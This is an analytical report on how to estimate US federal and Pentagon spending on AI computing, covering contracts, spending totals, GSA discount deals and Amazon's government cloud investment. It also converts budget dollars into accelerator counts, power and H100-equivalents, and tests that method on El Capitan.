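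The small obligation is also a poor measure of how much the military used Claude. Michael said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that much of that use came through Palantir, a data analytics company whose software already had approval for classified work. The cost of running Claude there would have been part of what Palantir charged, or part of a cloud company's bill. An estimator who looked only at the $2 million obligated under Anthropic's own award might conclude that the military had hardly used the company's models.

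In May 2026, the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Permission to run on a network is separate from an order, so an estimate should count each agreement as zero until a funded order appears.

The difference between a contract's ceiling and its obligations could soon have legal consequences. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require security reporting from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. OpenAI's 2025 award would meet that threshold if measured by its ceiling, but its recorded obligations are far below $100 million.

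### The $9 billion cloud contract and the $10 billion software agreement

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability is the contract most likely to include large amounts of rented computing. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Each company has its own parent contract, and a database may list each one at the full $9 billion, so adding them would give $36 billion, four times the real limit.

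Offices across the department order cloud services at every level of classification. By mid-2024, officials valued these orders at roughly $1 billion, about a ninth of the ceiling. That figure may exceed the amount obligated at the time, because an order's value can include optional later years that the office has not yet funded.

Most of the money probably pays for computing in the broad sense, which includes storage, databases, networking and ordinary servers for email and payroll systems. The cloud companies also sell other firms' software through their online marketplaces. To separate out the accelerators, an estimator would need the itemised bill, with the type of chip and the hours of use, and the public record normally stops at the order's total and a short description. Orders for classified work may not appear at all. (The intelligence agencies also have their own cloud contracts.)

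The Army's August 2025 agreement with Palantir is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It combined 75 existing arrangements, 15 of them direct contracts with Palantir and 60 related ones, and other parts of the military can also use it. The Army said it did not have to spend the full amount.

Because the agreement replaced older contracts, orders under it will rise as those contracts run out, even if the Army buys no more software than before. The total of each year's orders under the old and new contracts is a better measure of growth. The reseller problem should shrink, since the Army said it would buy directly to avoid resellers' fees.

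Palantir mainly sells software and support, but a subscription can also include a good deal of computing, because the software needs servers to run on and increasingly uses large AI models. If Palantir rents that capacity from Amazon or Microsoft, the same dollar is paid twice, first by the Army to Palantir and then by Palantir to the cloud company. If the Army supplies its own cloud capacity, the computing is covered by a different contract rather than the Palantir order.

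| Award | Ceiling | Possible computing share | What the public record can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI awards of 2025 | $200 million each | Unknown; models, possibly Google's chips | Amount obligated, without a split |
| Joint cloud contract | $9 billion, shared | Probably most, but only part of it accelerators | Totals for unclassified orders |
| Army and Palantir | $10 billion | Probably a minority, and close to nothing where the Army supplies the cloud | Totals for orders, without a split |

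For all three, the obligations on the orders are the most that could have gone to computing so far.

Contract records can disappear from the public data after they are published. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that this happened to about $200 million of contracts. The largest was a $142 million award to ECS Federal for analysing drone and satellite surveillance under Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. A defence official justified the deletion on national security grounds. Saving a dated copy of each record would help anyone building an estimate over several years to distinguish deletions from real falls in spending.

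### AI tools for a dollar or less

A price can also be too low to indicate how much the government uses a service. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, signed promotional deals with AI companies in the second half of 2025. In August, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. The September deal for xAI's Grok cost $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025). Google charged $0.47 for a package that combined AI with cloud services (GSA, 2025).

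At these prices, an agency with 50,000 employees could use a chatbot all day and add almost nothing to the spending data. Many such purchases would be far too small to require an entry in the procurement database. The supplier still has to pay for the chips and electricity, and presumably hopes that agencies will grow dependent on the product and pay more later.

The move to charging by use may have begun. Carahsoft gave 30 September 2026 as the last day of the $0.47 price, and the same month GSA announced discounted prices for ChatGPT that depend on how much an agency uses. Charging by use will make the spending data more informative, since a higher bill will usually mean more work for the supplier's computers. But the change will also cause a misleading jump in spending. If an agency paid $1 in fiscal 2026 and pays $2 million in 2027, its use of AI may have grown a little, a lot or not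 at all. A count of active users or of the text processed would be a better measure of growth over that period, but contract records do not normally include one.

### Amazon's $50 billion for government customers

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. It planned to start construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, groups of data centres with different levels of security. That is about twenty times the combined power that the Frontier and Aurora supercomputers drew in benchmark tests. The comparison is rough because Amazon did not say whether its figure includes cooling and other overhead.

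Amazon would provide the $50 billion, own the data centres and chips, and bear the loss if agencies rented less than it expected. None of the money is federal spending, so the project could proceed without a new appropriation, and an estimator would not find it in the federal budget. Amazon could also build less, because it announced "up to" $50 billion, and it gave no completion date.

Federal spending begins when an agency rents the capacity. Suppose Amazon spends $100 million on a cluster and agencies rent half of its hours for $25 million a year. After four years the agencies have paid $100 million and own none of the cluster, while Amazon has recovered its investment, not counting electricity and other running costs. Adding Amazon's $100 million to the agencies' $100 million would count the same cluster twice. As with Lux, a count by use would credit the agencies with half of the cluster.

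Federal agencies might not get all 1.3 gigawatts either, because GovCloud also serves defence contractors, universities and state governments that handle sensitive data. The secret regions serve a narrower set of customers, but Amazon did not say how it would divide the new capacity between GovCloud and the secret regions.

Rent for the new capacity could appear as orders under the joint cloud contract, as payments to a reseller or as part of a software subscription, and the classified part may not appear publicly. The rent could also come from the Pentagon's $46 billion request, if Congress approved it. In that case, adding the $46 billion to Amazon's $50 billion would count some of the same computers twice.

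## Government-wide totals of AI spending and why they disagree

Several organisations have published totals for federal AI spending, ranging from $2.8 billion to $91.8 billion. The totals differ mostly because each organisation counted different things. None of them set out to measure computing, so an estimator still has to trace budget lines and contracts one by one.

### The Brookings count of AI contracts

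The $91.8 billion figure comes from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), one of a series of studies published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The study covers 1,743 new federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Their potential value, which assumes that agencies use every contract in full, was $91.8 billion. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or about 8 percent of that.

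The Defense Department had 76 percent of the contracts and 98.9 percent of the potential value. Its share of obligations, the money committed, may be lower. In the previous study, it had 95 percent of the potential value but about 83 percent of the obligations, based on the $557 million that TIME reported for the department.

As with the Pentagon's contract announcements, a phrase search picks up AI consultants but misses GPU servers if the description does not mention AI. Denford and colleagues say the share of spending that goes to data centres cannot be worked out. According to Dawson, Denford and Desouza in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the companies with the most contract value include Palantir, MITRE, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. These companies mainly sell software, research and staff time, so computing is probably less than half of the total.

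The $91.8 billion may also be inflated, because Denford and colleagues describe no adjustment for ceilings that several companies share.

### Checking the twentyfold increase

The study reports that potential value rose 1,912 percent, from $4.6 billion in the 2024 study to $91.8 billion in the 2026 one. Neither figure is an annual total, and the later one covers 31 months of new contracts.

The earlier figure comes from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 489 new contracts and dated them to the year ending in August 2023. The 2026 study dates the same contracts to a period of about 20 months, from January 2022 to September 2023.

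The $4.6 billion also seems to include older contracts. Larson and colleagues count 657 Defense Department contracts, more than the whole new batch. That count makes sense only if it includes the department's 254 contracts from the first study in the series, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*. Subtracting that study's $355 million leaves about $4.2 billion for the new contracts.

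| Comparison of potential value | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion | 20 times |
| New contracts per year, if the earlier batch covers 12 months | $4.2 billion | $35.5 billion | 8 times |
| New contracts per year, if the earlier batch covers 20 months | $2.5 billion | $35.5 billion | 14 times |

The growth is still very fast, but nearly all of the earlier amount was unfunded. Agencies had not obligated any money under 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each, which together account for $4.1 billion of that amount. Obligations, calculated the same way, grew by a factor of 7 to 11.

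Another count shows little growth. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, searched the federal procurement database for AI contracts and found $5.6 billion in obligations over fiscal years 2022 to 2024 (*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, 2025). Annual spending rose 6 percent over the period. Defence spending made up 72 percent of the total and grew 1 percent.

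A surge after September 2024, when Deltek's period ends, could explain part of the difference in growth but not the difference in level. Deltek found nearly $1.9 billion a year, while the Brookings studies had found only $675 million under all AI contracts from 2016 to the summer of 2023. Deltek must have used a much broader definition.

### The federal research total

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) counts research funding instead of contracts. The council coordinates science policy for the White House, and agencies report their own figures to it. For fiscal 2026 the President requested $2.8 billion for AI research, with $1,834.0 million for programmes mainly about AI and $988.8 million for AI work within other fields, such as data management and cybersecurity.

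The Defense Department has only 23 percent of this total. The supplement leaves out purchases of weapons and office software, which make the department so prominent in contract counts. The National Institutes of Health has the largest amount of any single agency, $748 million.

The AI total also leaves out most of the government's research supercomputing. The supplement lists a request of $1,429.8 million for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications as a separate category, and agencies counted only $153.1 million of that as AI. The Energy Department counted $75.4 million of its $744.7 million, or about 10 percent, although its large machines can run AI work. The computing category is therefore a better starting point than the AI total for estimating AI-capable hardware.

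Even for one department, AI spending figures differ between documents. The supplement lists $531 million for AI research at the Energy Department in the 2026 request, while the department's own compilation implies about $890 million for the same year. Part of the gap may be the difference between requested and enacted funding, and the department may also count AI work that the supplement leaves out.

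The supplement lists $4.2 billion for AI research in 2025, which Congress had enacted, and $2.8 billion for 2026, which was still the President's request when the document came out in May 2026. According to the council, final amounts tend to be higher than requests in priority fields like this one, so the actual drop may be smaller than the one-third these figures suggest.

### The Pentagon's $13.4 billion for autonomy

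In June 2025 a reporter asked Pentagon officials for the total AI request for fiscal 2026 and how it compared with 2025. According to the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a senior official replied with a different number, $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* gives the breakdown:

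| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion |
| Underwater vehicles | $0.7 billion |
| Ground vehicles | $0.2 billion |
| Software that lets the systems work together | $1.2 billion |

About nine-tenths of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles, and a drone with a human pilot on the ground may use very little AI. The slide in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) is headed "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems", which is more accurate than MeriTalk's description of the money as being for "autonomy and AI systems". MeriTalk also reported $200 million for AI and automation technology, which the transcript shows was meant to speed up the Pentagon's financial audits.

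The $13.4 billion is spread across the budget, although the official called it a "line". Sherman (2025) traced it in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* by searching budget documents for words such as "autonomous".

The figure includes reconciliation money. For example, the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists $1.2 billion for medium-sized uncrewed ships. Three other lines have AI in their names and total $895 million: $500 million for Cyber Command, $250 million for an AI "ecosystem" and $145 million for attack drones and naval systems. The first two could include data-centre computing, but the document doesn't list it separately. Another $1 billion is for a classified cyber programme, and the document doesn't indicate whether it involves AI.

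Keyword searches of the defence budget produce larger totals. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* found $20.9 billion in requests for AI-related programmes, about 24 times the roughly $855 million that the research supplement lists for the same department and year. Deltek's method selects whole programmes, so a weapon with one AI component could add its full cost to the total.

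### What each total includes

| | Brookings contracts | Federal research | Pentagon autonomy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | If the description mentions AI | A small part | Probably mostly those on board vehicles |
| Government salaries | No | Probably, for some researchers | Probably not |
| Weapons | If the description mentions AI | Research only | Yes |
| Classified work | No | Probably little | Unclear |
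| Reconciliation money | Yes, once obligated | None identified for 2026 | Yes |

The entry for classified research is an inference. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research office take part in the programme behind the supplement, but neither appears in its list of budgets.

| Total | Definition | Stage of spending | Period | Likely share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
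| Brookings, $7.2 billion | Contracts with AI in the description | Obligation | September 2023 to March 2026 | Unknown, probably a minority |
| Brookings, $91.8 billion | The same contracts, used in full | Contract ceiling | September 2023 to March 2026 | Unknown, and agencies may never order most of it |
| Deltek, $5.6 billion | AI contracts, broadly defined | Obligation | Fiscal 2022 to 2024 | Unknown |
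| Deltek, $20.9 billion | Defence programmes related to AI | Request | Fiscal 2025 | Probably small |
| Federal research, $2.8 billion | AI research reported by agencies | Request | Fiscal 2026 | About 5 percent identified, possibly more within AI programmes |
| Pentagon autonomy, $13.4 billion | Uncrewed vehicles and their software | Request | Fiscal 2026 | Probably small |

### A sum that counts money twice

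The research supplement's chart divides the $7.8 billion request into AI and 11 other fields. The fuller $2.8 billion AI total includes $988.8 million that the chart counts under those other fields. A reader could easily count that money twice by replacing the chart's AI figure with the fuller total and adding the other fields unchanged.

| In millions of dollars | AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
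| Wrong | 2,822.8 | 5,998.1 | 8,820.9 |
| Corrected | 2,822.8 | 5,009.3 | 7,832.1 |

The correction works because the supplement states exactly how much of the money overlaps. Nobody has published the overlap between totals from different organisations. Adding the $7.2 billion in contracts, the $2.8 billion for research and the $13.4 billion for autonomy gives $23.4 billion, but this sum mixes money committed over 31 months with requests for a single year, and it may also count some money twice. If a defence laboratory requests $10 million for AI research and then spends it on a contract with "AI" in the description, that money appears in both the research and contract totals. To remove the overlap, an estimator would have to match individual contracts to budget lines.

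### Can the Pentagon identify its own AI spending?

In 2022 GAO reviewed nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans and found that they did not fully describe resources and investments. The Pentagon had started an inventory of its AI work, but the inventory left out classified activities. A later GAO review, reported by FEDweek, found that the Pentagon had not assigned anyone to define and identify its AI workforce. Without that definition, the Pentagon could not give a reliable figure for AI salaries.

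The department's general accounts are also weak. GAO reports that it still cannot get a clean audit opinion, and it aims to get one by the end of 2028. Better accounts would make any spending total more trustworthy, although financial statements do not normally separate AI from other technology.

The budget labels new programmes somewhat better than it used to. The 2026 request had a separate category for autonomy, and the 2027 request has named programmes for the $46 billion of AI infrastructure. There is much less sign that the Pentagon can identify AI spending inside its older programmes. At the 2025 briefing, a Navy official said only that AI was present throughout many weapon systems. Civilian agencies may not be much better at this, since GAO reported in April 2026 that officials found AI-related costs hard to understand.

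### Using the totals to follow trends

An incomplete total can still show a trend if it misses about the same share of spending every year. For example, if a search consistently finds only 30 percent of AI contracts, a doubling in its total reflects a real doubling. The research supplement is the best of these sources for tracking trends because agencies report several years together under the same categories. Its AI total rose by 7 percent from 2024 to 2025, and both figures reflect enacted funding.

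Totals from separate editions are riskier to compare. ExecutiveGov's *Deltek Report* gives Deltek's figure for fiscal 2020 to 2022 as $7.7 billion, with spending up 36 percent. For fiscal 2021 to 2023, Deltek reported $4.8 billion, up 38 percent. Both periods include 2021 and 2022, so under a single definition, spending in 2023 would have to be $2.9 billion lower than in 2020. Such a drop is unlikely given the strong growth in both editions, so Deltek probably changed its definition.

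Even when the search terms stay the same, relabelling can make AI spending appear to grow. Suppose an agency spends $100 million every year on the same image-analysis software. In 2023, contracts worth $20 million of that total mention AI. By 2026, AI has become a White House priority, and contracts worth $80 million mention it. A keyword search would show the agency's AI spending quadrupling.

The Pentagon's autonomy category, for example, was new in 2026 but covered kinds of systems the Pentagon was already funding. Officials described the Navy's $5.3 billion share as $2.2 billion more than in 2025, so the Navy already had about $3.1 billion for such systems in 2025. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Budget Request Overview Book* shows $1.4 billion in 2025 for just three drone aircraft, the Triton, Stingray and Reaper.

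DefenseScoop (2026) compares the 2026 request with $53.6 billion for 2027, a fourfold increase, but the 2027 figure also covers logistics, training and defence against drones. The vehicles and software in it come to $21.4 billion, about 60 percent more than in 2026. Even this comparison is rough, because the $53.6 billion is all reconciliation money and so leaves out drones in the regular budget. The $58.5 billion that MeriTalk reports for AI and joint command networks in 2027 is no better a comparison, because it covers data centres and command systems instead of drones.

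Relabelling is harder to detect in the Brookings data. The number of new contracts per month rose by 40 to 130 percent, depending on the length of the earlier period, while their average potential value rose about sixfold, from roughly $9 million to $53 million. Most of the growth therefore came from larger contracts rather than more of them. Some of the larger contracts could still be replacements for older ones that covered similar work without mentioning AI. An estimator could look up the contracts that the 20 or so largest replaced and count only the increase in value as growth.

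## Converting dollars into chips, power and computing capacity

Once an estimator has found a budget line that would pay for AI hardware, three short formulas turn the dollars into chips, electrical power and computing capacity:

- accelerators = money × hardware share ÷ installed cost per accelerator
- IT power = accelerators × power per accelerator
- H100-equivalents = accelerators × relative performance

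| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Money | The amount available at one stage of the budget process, such as a request or an appropriation |
| Hardware share | The fraction that pays for servers and the network between them, after buildings, power supply, storage, software and management |
| Installed cost per accelerator | The chip, its share of the rest of the rack, and the work of connecting the rack to power, cooling and the network |
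| Power per accelerator | The chip's share of the rack's electricity, plus an allowance for other computing equipment |
| Relative performance | The chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second |

Suppose an agency has $100 million, spends 70 percent of it on hardware and pays $70,000 per installed accelerator. It gets 1,000 accelerators. If each needs 2.1 kilowatts of IT power and is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, together they need 2.1 megawatts and provide 2,500 H100-equivalents of computing capacity.

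The hardware share and the installed cost must treat buildings the same way. An estimator who subtracts building costs from the budget and then uses a price per accelerator that includes buildings counts those costs twice.

### What an accelerator costs

A published price may cover the chip alone or its share of the price of a complete server, and the gap between the two is widening. The table gives Nvidia prices per accelerator, before installation.

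| Chip | Chip alone | Share of a complete server or rack |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $24,000–35,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $36,000–49,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $42,000–90,000 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | $108,000–126,000 |

GB200 and GB300 are versions of the Blackwell generation, and Rubin is its successor. Most of the figures for the older chips come from the *Methodology* for the chip sales database of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates prices from company statements, analysts and press reports. Its H100 price range fits a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that the company had sold four million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

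Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and price estimates for a GB300 rack range from $3 million to $6.5 million. The best evidence is probably Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which draws on actual purchase orders, slightly altered to hide the buyer. A rack in those orders cost just under $5.0 million, or about $69,000 per chip. The orders were small, so a large cloud company would pay less. Installation in an existing data centre brings the total to about $5.7 million, or $79,000 per chip. Dividing a budget by the price of the bare chip, about $44,000, would therefore overestimate the number of chips by 80 percent.

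Rubin racks cost much more, partly because memory has become expensive. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates a price of $7.8 million per rack for the largest cloud companies, including about $2 million of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Bernstein, another investment bank, expects $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Both figures are analysts' estimates, so they are weaker evidence than the GB300 orders.

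### Buildings, power and running costs

For a site whose chips are unknown, it is easier to work from the cost per megawatt of IT power.

| Estimate | Servers and network | Buildings and power supply | Total per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current | $26 million | $12 million | $38 million |
| Epoch AI, earlier | $30 million | $14 million | $44 million |
| Foxconn, with Rubin chips | No split | No split | Up to $47 million |

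The current figures are in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres, and the earlier ones are in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI uses one figure for every generation of chips because the price per watt had hardly changed over time, though Rubin may break that pattern. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the estimate from Foxconn, which builds servers, but does not make clear whether it means IT power or the power of the whole site. On Epoch AI's numbers, the cost is $38 million per megawatt of IT power, or about $30 million per megawatt of power for the whole site.

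These figures cover substations but not power plants. A military site that had to generate its own electricity would cost more.

Electricity is cheap by comparison. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overhead. Under these assumptions, electricity for one megawatt of IT capacity costs about $590,000 a year (1,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834). Foxconn's figure is $1.3 million, roughly twice as much.

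In Epoch AI's model, the full annual cost is about $8.5 million per megawatt, with the price of the hardware and buildings spread over their working lives. The cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. It is $13 million with a three-year life and $7 million with a seven-year life.

### The extra cost of a secure site

A data centre for highly classified work needs controlled access, protection against eavesdropping and, often, vetted builders. It must also be separate from commercial systems. Amazon's government regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Amazon cannot use spare machines in one to cover a shortage in the other, so each secure site needs its own reserve.

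Amazon's plan for government data centres gives a rough idea of how much this adds. The plan is to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt. If the 1.3 gigawatts is IT power, Amazon is paying no more than Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary site. If it is the power of the whole site, the ordinary cost would be about $30 million per megawatt, and Amazon's buildings would have to cost nearly twice as much as usual to explain the difference. Some of the capacity is also for unclassified work, which should lower the average.

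A 50 percent construction premium is a reasonable but rough middle assumption. The Pentagon wants hardened buildings at several sites, and it has less experience than Amazon in building data centres this large.

### What $29.5 billion could buy

The Pentagon's largest AI procurement line, $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, is still a request. The numbers below are estimates of what the money could buy if Congress appropriated all of it, not counts of existing computers.

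The Pentagon could hardly place large orders before 2027, so the chips are more likely to be Rubin than Blackwell. The low, central and high cases refer to the amount of computing, so the low case uses the highest prices.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware share | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Price of a 72-chip rack | $11.4 million | $9.1 million | $7.8 million |
| Installation per rack | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
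| Installed cost per accelerator | $168,000 | $136,000 | $118,000 |
| Power per accelerator | 3.2 kW | 3.2 kW | 3.2 kW |
| Relative performance | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The high case uses Morgan Stanley's rack price and the central case uses Bernstein's. The low case adds 25 percent to Bernstein's price, because the small buyers in Data Gravity's orders paid about that much more for a GB300 rack than Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to pay. Installation costs are those of a GB300 rack.

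Hardware takes about 60 percent of the budget in the central estimate. A Rubin chip that needs 3.2 kilowatts would require about $38,000 of ordinary building and power supply, at $12 million per megawatt. A 50 percent premium for security raises that to $58,000. Hardware would then account for $136,000 of the $194,000 total per chip, or 70 percent. If storage, the main network switches, software and management took 15 percent of the whole budget, the hardware share would fall to about 60 percent. An 80 percent share would require the Pentagon to reuse some existing buildings. A 40 percent share would be consistent with construction at three times the commercial cost, with about a third of the budget going to other things.

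Power is the least certain of the technical inputs. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Data Gravity expects a Rubin rack to draw about 250 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts per chip. Adding Epoch AI's 14 percent allowance for other computing equipment raises that to 4.0. The 3.2 kilowatts used here is roughly halfway between 2.5 and 4.0. Nvidia rates the chip's performance at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 8.8 times 1,979 trillion.

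| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for hardware | $29.5 billion × 0.4 = $11.8 billion | $29.5 billion × 0.6 = $17.7 billion | $29.5 billion × 0.8 = $23.6 billion |
| Accelerators | $11.8 billion ÷ $168,000 = 70,000 | $17.7 billion ÷ $136,000 = 130,000 | $23.6 billion ÷ $118,000 = 200,000 |
| IT power | 70,000 × 3.2 kW = 224 MW | 130,000 × 3.2 kW = 416 MW | 200,000 × 3.2 kW = 640 MW |
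| H100-equivalents | 70,000 × 8.8 = 0.62 million | 130,000 × 8.8 = 1.14 million | 200,000 × 8.8 = 1.76 million |

The cost per megawatt offers a partial check. At Foxconn's $47 million per megawatt, $29.5 billion would buy about 630 megawatts, close to the high case. That makes sense because the high case assumes the Pentagon pays almost as little as a large cloud company.

The $4.2 billion procurement line at the Defense Information Systems Agency would add about 18,500 accelerators on the central assumptions.

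### Which assumption moves the result most

Each row below changes one part of the central case and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130,000 | 1.14 million |
| Hardware share of 40% or 80% | 87,000 or 174,000 | 0.76 or 1.53 million |
| Installed cost of $168,000 or $118,000 | 105,000 or 150,000 | 0.93 or 1.32 million |
| GB300 chips at $79,000 instead of Rubin | 224,000 | 0.57 million |
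| Chips a year newer, if the recent trend holds | Depends on the price | 1.70 million |

The hardware share has the largest effect on the estimated number of accelerators, changing it by a factor of two. It is also the input the Pentagon has published the least about.

For computing capacity, the delivery date matters more. Assuming a chip one year newer than Rubin instead of a GB300 triples the result. The last row uses the average improvement since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. But improvement was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell arrived. The data also end in 2025, before the jump in memory prices.

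Buying GB300 instead of Rubin would give the Pentagon 70 percent more chips but half the computing capacity. A news report that gave only the chip count would make the weaker purchase look better.

Power per accelerator has little effect on the estimated number of chips, but a range of 2.5 to 4.0 kilowatts would put total power in the central case between 325 and 520 megawatts.

### How the $12.3 billion in operating money changes the answer

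Sovereign AI also includes $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance, and it would be wrong to apply the hardware formulas to that money. The computing capacity it adds depends on how the Pentagon uses it.

The $12.3 billion is far too much to be for electricity. Powering the central case's 416 megawatts would cost about $250 million a year on Epoch AI's assumptions and $540 million on Foxconn's, so the money would cover more than 20 years of electricity even at the higher price.

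The Pentagon could rent accelerators instead. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a retail price of $5.00 per chip per hour. At that price, $12.3 billion would buy 2.46 billion accelerator-hours, enough to run about 281,000 GB300s for one year, or 0.71 million H100-equivalents. Spread over four years, the same money would rent about 70,000 chips at a time, or 0.18 million H100-equivalents. Secure capacity would probably cost more than the retail price, although the Pentagon should get a discount on an order this large. Owning the same chip costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour.

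Third, the operating money could pay for space in other companies' data centres. Data Gravity cites a commercial rate of about $196 per kilowatt per month, or roughly $1 billion a year for 416 megawatts. The Pentagon would then need fewer new buildings and could spend more of the $29.5 billion on hardware. Raising the hardware share from 60 to 80 percent would increase the central case from 130,000 accelerators to 174,000. This use of the money would probably add the most lasting capacity, but it may not be possible for the most sensitive work.

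### Testing the method on El Capitan

Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) gives the price of the Energy Department's El Capitan as $600 million. The machine has 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer*.

An estimator who knew only the price and the 2024 delivery date would probably have assumed H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Epoch AI's middle price for an H100 in 2024 is about $28,200, and according to one breakdown, an H100 server costs 38 percent more than its chips alone. That gives about $39,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

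| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, with 68% of the money for hardware | $600 million × 0.68 ÷ $39,000 = 10,500 | 44,544 |
| Accelerators, with all the money for hardware | $600 million ÷ $39,000 = 15,400 | 44,544 |
| Peak power, given the true number of accelerators | 44,544 × 1.22 kW = 54 MW | 34.8 MW |

The first prediction, which uses Epoch AI's commercial hardware share of 26/38, is too low by a factor of more than four. Part of the error is the building. Auten and Epperly, in *The Road to El Capitan*, describe the work on power and cooling as a separate project, finished for less than $100 million. So the $600 million was for the machine, and the second prediction is the fairer one. (The project upgraded an existing site to 85 megawatts, at a small fraction of the $12 million per megawatt that a new data centre costs. The Pentagon could save a great deal if it had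 suitable buildings to upgrade.)

The second prediction is still too low by a factor of 2.9, and price must explain nearly all of the gap. The laboratory paid about $13,500 per accelerator for the complete machine, less than half the price of an H100 alone.

Timing is one likely reason for the low price. Livermore had early versions of the hardware on site from 2021, before the H100 went on sale, and AnandTech's *El Capitan installation begins* gave the $600 million figure before the machine was running, so the laboratory had probably agreed its price before the AI boom. Another likely reason is Nvidia's gross margin, which Epoch AI puts at about 75 percent. That implies a $28,000 chip costs about $7,000 to make, so a supplier that badly wanted a famous customer had plenty of room to charge less. The MI300A also combines the accelerator and an ordinary processor in one package, which saves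 buying the processors separately.

The power estimate was closer but still 56 percent too high. It multiplies the H100's 700 watts by 1.74, Epoch AI's general factor for the rest of the equipment. Lockwood's *El Capitan* gives the actual peak as 34.8 megawatts, or about 780 watts per accelerator with everything included. The machine's accelerators already contain its processors, so it has less other equipment to power.

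If the Pentagon got El Capitan's discount, the central case would rise from 130,000 accelerators to about 380,000, well above the high case. Such a discount is unlikely while private companies are competing for the same chips, but the worked estimate's range does not allow for one because it is based on market prices.

### Common errors

Counting rent as purchases makes the government's computing appear to grow every year. An agency that spends $100 million a year renting GB300s at $5.00 an hour each has about 2,280 of them at any time. An estimator who mistakes the rent for purchases at $79,000 each would add 1,270 chips every year and count 6,300 after five years, nearly three times what the agency can use.

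Hardware also wears out or becomes too slow to be worth its electricity. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip will likely last three to six years. Replacing the central case's $17.7 billion of hardware every five years would cost about $3.5 billion a year. The Pentagon's published plan for the whole budget line never exceeds $438 million a year after 2027. Without more money, most of the fleet would be gone or obsolete by the mid-2030s, though a running total of purchases would still include it.

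Mixing precisions can produce far larger errors. El Capitan's peak is 2.79 exaflops at 64 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 1,400 H100-equivalents. At 8 bits, each of El Capitan's roughly 44,000 MI300A chips is about as fast as an H100, so the correct figure is about 44,000.

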